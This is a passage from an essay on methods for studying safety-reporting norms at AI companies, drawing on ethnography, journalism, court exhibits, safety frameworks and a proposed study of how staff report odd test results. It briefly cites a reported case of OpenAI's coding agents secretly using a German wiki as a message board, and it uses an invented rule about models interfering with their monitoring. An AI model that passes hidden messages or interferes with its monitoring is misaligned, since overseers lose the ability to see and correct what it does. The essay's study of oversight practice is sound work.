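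He had no security clearance and couldn't watch anyone design a weapon, so he got to know the scientists outside the laboratory. In an interview with Guernica, he said he had lived in three houses with people who worked there, gone to a different church each Sunday, and joined the laboratory's singles' group and its basketball and baseball teams. He said the fieldwork lasted two years, while MIT Technology Review's *Inside the Bomb Factory* (1997) gives two and a half.

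Many of the scientists were Christians deeply convinced that their work was moral. According to the book's publisher, University of California Press, others were liberals who had opposed the Vietnam War. So the laboratory had not simply hired people with the same political outlook. Gusterson argued that newcomers learned at the laboratory to see weapons work as normal and ethical, and that the secrecy rules, which limited what they could say even to their families, tied them more closely to each other. He mostly describes socialisation, although people who couldn't accept the work may have turned down the job or left early.

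A researcher could do something similar in San Francisco by living in a shared house with AI staff, provided she told her housemates what she was doing. She would soon learn whose opinions they cared about, and whether anyone talked admiringly about a colleague who had delayed a launch. But she would hardly ever see the two days before a release in which our engineer has to decide. She might also come to like her housemates, as Gusterson did the scientist he debated. This would help her understand them but could make her less willing to publish something that hurt them.

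### Reporters and former employees

Some journalists already do part of this work. Jasmine Sun, who writes about the AI industry, described her "AI ethnographies" to the podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi in June 2026. She interviews researchers from frontier companies, both friends and strangers, for an hour off the record about their views of AI. When she asked what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old, almost all of them said they had no idea.

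Sun asked everyone the same question, which makes the answers comparable. But she didn't say how many people she had asked, and nobody else can check conversations that were off the record. She also described how "doomer" had become an insult for people who want to slow AI down. If engineers keep quiet about odd results to avoid the label, that would be a norm against caution. Sun's evidence is about talk and status in Silicon Valley, so it doesn't show whether the label affects what people report at work.

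Reporters can publish within days, and insiders give them documents they would not give an academic. However, reporters look for conflict because it is news, so they rarely cover routine cases, such as a tester who reports a glitch and is thanked for it. Former employees such as David Robinson and Shaya Zarkesh know their companies far better than any reporter, but they write to persuade. Their accounts are most useful for finding specific meetings, dates and documents that a researcher can then ask other people about.

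### Written records

If the researcher has the original version of a record, nobody can change it to fit later events. This is an advantage of records as evidence, though each kind of record has its own weakness.

| Record | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Successive safety frameworks | When a company added, weakened or dropped a promise | Staff may not do what the company promised |
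| Model reports | Which tests the company says it ran before a release | The company chooses which results to include |
| Incident reports | Who noticed a failure, when, and what they did next | They cover only failures that someone noticed and disclosed |
| Job advertisements | What experience and attitudes the company asks for | Recruiters reuse old text, and managers may hire different people |
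| Career histories | Who had worked together before a practice spread | Job titles are vague, and shared employers don't prove shared views |
| Court exhibits | What people wrote when they expected privacy | Lawyers pick documents that help their side |

Combining several kinds of record is often more useful than studying one closely. Suppose a company's job advertisements start asking for "concern about catastrophic risks" in March. If reports of safety concerns then rise only among people hired after March, the company has probably hired people who already held the norm. If they rise equally among long-serving staff, something other than hiring has changed.

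Researchers can also study public documents in bulk. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026) tracked how often OpenAI used words such as "ethics" and "safety" in its publications between December 2015 and July 2025, and examined passages to see what the company meant by them. This method can show when a company's vocabulary changed, but not whether its engineers talk the same way, since public statements often pass through communications staff.

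Companies and evaluators published several useful records in 2026. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites OpenAI's description of how it monitors its own coding agents and a risk report by METR. It also cites a Fortune article from September. According to the article's headline, OpenAI's agents had secretly used a German wiki as a message board and the company "stayed quiet about it for weeks". The time between an incident and its disclosure is worth recording because it is some indication of whom a company thinks it has to tell, and how soon.

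The most revealing records normally stay private. Barkett and colleagues point out that studying how standards drift requires detailed documentation, which organisations withhold while they are intact. After the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, American regulators released about half a million of its employees' emails, which researchers have studied ever since. AI companies have not released anything similar, but a lawsuit has made some of OpenAI's files public.

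### The exhibits in Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, accused it of betraying its non-profit mission, and the case went to trial in Oakland in the spring of 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026) reported that the jury saw hundreds of pieces of evidence over three weeks. The evidence included emails, text messages and the private journal of OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, which KTVU's *Live updates* mentioned among the trial's revelations.

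One exhibit that bears directly on safety norms is a photograph of a trophy shaped like a golden donkey's backside. Years before the trial, Musk had called an intern, Joshua Achiam, a "jackass" for challenging him over AI safety at a company meeting, and colleagues then gave Achiam the trophy. The judge allowed the jury to see the photograph, according to Mint's *The messy courtroom drama over AI’s biggest breakup*.

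The trophy is good evidence of approval, because people took the trouble to reward Achiam, then an intern, for standing up to one of the company's most powerful backers. It is less clear that the whole company approved, because Dario Amodei, who then led a safety team at OpenAI, helped to award the trophy. The norm may have belonged mainly to the safety staff, and several of those involved may have held it before they joined. Achiam later became OpenAI's chief futurist, so the episode didn't end his career there.

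Court exhibits are far from a random sample of a company's papers. *Musk, OpenAI Spar Over AG OKs, Altman Firing, AI Safety* (Koenig, 2026) reported that Musk, OpenAI and Microsoft were fighting in February over what the jury would see. The judge also made clear that she didn't want the trial to become a debate about AI's dangers. Much of the evidence therefore concerned founders, money and control, and a researcher would learn little from it about how an ordinary tester handled an odd result. *Could anything but profit steer AI* (Associated Press) explained that the jury found Musk had sued too late, so it never decided whose account was right.

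### Comparing two versions of a policy

Safety frameworks are much easier to get than private journals, and companies revise them often. To compare two versions, a researcher can go through these steps:

1. Split each version into separate promises.
2. For each promise, note what triggers it, what the company must do, how firm the wording is and who decides.
3. Have two people do this separately, without telling them which version is newer, and measure how often they agree.
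4. Look for missing promises in the company's other documents.
5. List what happened between the two dates, such as incidents, rivals' releases, new laws and changes of staff.

Here are two invented versions of a rule that would apply to our engineer's result:

- Version A: "If a model interferes with its monitoring in any test, we will delay its release until the head of safety has approved a written explanation."
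- Version B: "If testing reveals material interference with monitoring, we may consider delaying release, taking into account comparable models on the market."

| What to code | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Any interference | "Material" interference |
| Firmness | "Will" | "May consider" |
| Who decides | The head of safety | Not stated |
| What ends the delay | An approved written explanation | Not stated |
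| Comparison with rivals | None | Allowed |

Under version A, a handful of unexplained runs would delay the release, while under version B the company could release every model on time without breaking its policy. If B is newer, the promise has weakened, but the researcher still has to check that the stronger promise hasn't moved to another document. Anthropic, for example, published a separate compliance framework in December 2025 while its Responsible Scaling Policy was still in force, so someone who read only one of them could think a commitment had been deleted when it had moved to the other.

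It is hard to infer a company's motives from the wording of its documents. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, but the final version, released in August 2025, did not. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that Grok 4, which the company had released in July, exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests. xAI may have removed the thresholds because its model had exceeded them, or because it decided they were badly designed. The two documents don't show why the thresholds were removed, but an interview with someone who edited the draft might.

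### A culture score that measures text

In that assessment, SaferAI scored 12 companies from 0% to 100% on each of 65 criteria. A company got 0% if its framework didn't mention a practice and more if it described the practice in detail. Firm wording such as "we will" scored higher than "we may consider". No company scored more than 34% overall, and the median was 18%.

One group of criteria covers "risk culture", which includes the example leaders set, awareness of risk and whether staff can speak up. NVIDIA scored highest, at 75%, for describing how it builds attention to risk into daily work. Anthropic and xAI scored 50%, and eight of the 12 companies scored 10% or less.

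SaferAI did not measure what staff at any of the companies did, so its scores don't show that NVIDIA's staff are the most careful in the industry. A company would get 0% if its framework never mentioned reporting odd results, even if its engineers reported every one. It could also get a high score for publishing a good paragraph that its engineers have never read. xAI, which got the second-highest score for risk culture, released Grok 4 without a model card (a public report on a model's tests and limits), despite a commitment in its framework to share evaluation results.

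The assessment acknowledges that outsiders can't tell these cases apart without independent audits, and that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. Such rankings depend heavily on the choice of evidence. SaferAI gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. AI Lab Watch, which considers more than the frameworks, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%.

The scores are still a useful measure of what companies are willing to promise. If researchers knew how often staff at each company report odd results, they could check whether companies with better-written policies also have more careful staff.

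### One study of the late test result

Researchers could find out where safety norms come from at two AI companies by combining interviews, ethnography and records. They would need permission from both companies and would study the research, safety, security and product teams at each.

The researchers would start with records, searching the companies' test logs for the past year for odd results that a staff member had opened within a week of a release. They would then check which of these led to a report, since reports alone leave out every result that nobody reported. The logs should come from before the companies agreed to the study, because staff who know about it may report more. An independent data manager would replace names with codes so that neither company could use the study to punish anyone.

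Interviewers would then speak to about 60 people who had opened one of these results, including some who have since left, without knowing who had reported theirs. They would ask each person about the decision whether to report the result, and then about what the person's manager, teammates and outside friends would have expected.

Finally, an observer would spend the last two weeks before a release with each team. She would note how people respond when someone raises a problem, and who corrects a newcomer who ignores one. The companies and researchers would have to agree in advance on what she does if she sees a serious danger that nobody is reporting, since taking notes would not be enough.

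Each source of norms predicts a different pattern.

| Source of the norm | Test logs and reports | Interviews | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer | Teams in one company report at similar rates, and the two companies differ | People expect support from any department and mention what leaders did last time | Staff from any team correct a newcomer |
| Internal group | Teams in the same company differ | People expect teammates to approve and other teams to be annoyed | Testers encourage each other but speak more cautiously in front of product staff |
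| Outside community | People with the same outside ties report at similar rates in both companies | People name friends or researchers elsewhere whose opinion they care about | Staff appeal to outside standards when they disagree |
| Selection before hiring | New recruits report at their usual rate from their first weeks | People say they did the same in earlier jobs and would do it even if colleagues stopped | Staff report without looking for anyone's approval |

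The methods are most useful when they disagree. Suppose testers at one company opened 100 unusual results and reported 80, while product engineers opened 100 and reported 40. The 40-point gap has a margin of error of about 12 points, or more if a few people account for most of the results. These records suggest that the reporting norm belongs to the testers, but in interviews, nine in ten product engineers say that people should report such results and that their teammates would expect them to.

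Product engineers who endorse reporting in interviews but don't file reports might be telling the interviewer what she wants to hear. An observer might instead find that the reporting form asks for a technical diagnosis that testers can write in five minutes and product engineers can't write at all. Both teams would then have the norm, and the company could fix most of the problem with a shorter form. If the observer hears a product manager groan whenever someone opens the form, the engineers have probably learned to endorse reporting without doing it.

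Following people who change jobs would still give a better estimate of how much a company's culture matters. The study could also go wrong if AI agents sort the test results first, because people can't report results the agents never showed them. The researchers would have to count only the results that someone had opened.

If both companies refuse, a researcher can still interview former staff about particular decisions, compare their accounts with dated public documents and spend time where current staff meet after work. She could learn a lot about what people expected of each other, but without the test logs she wouldn't know how many odd results people saw and never mentioned.
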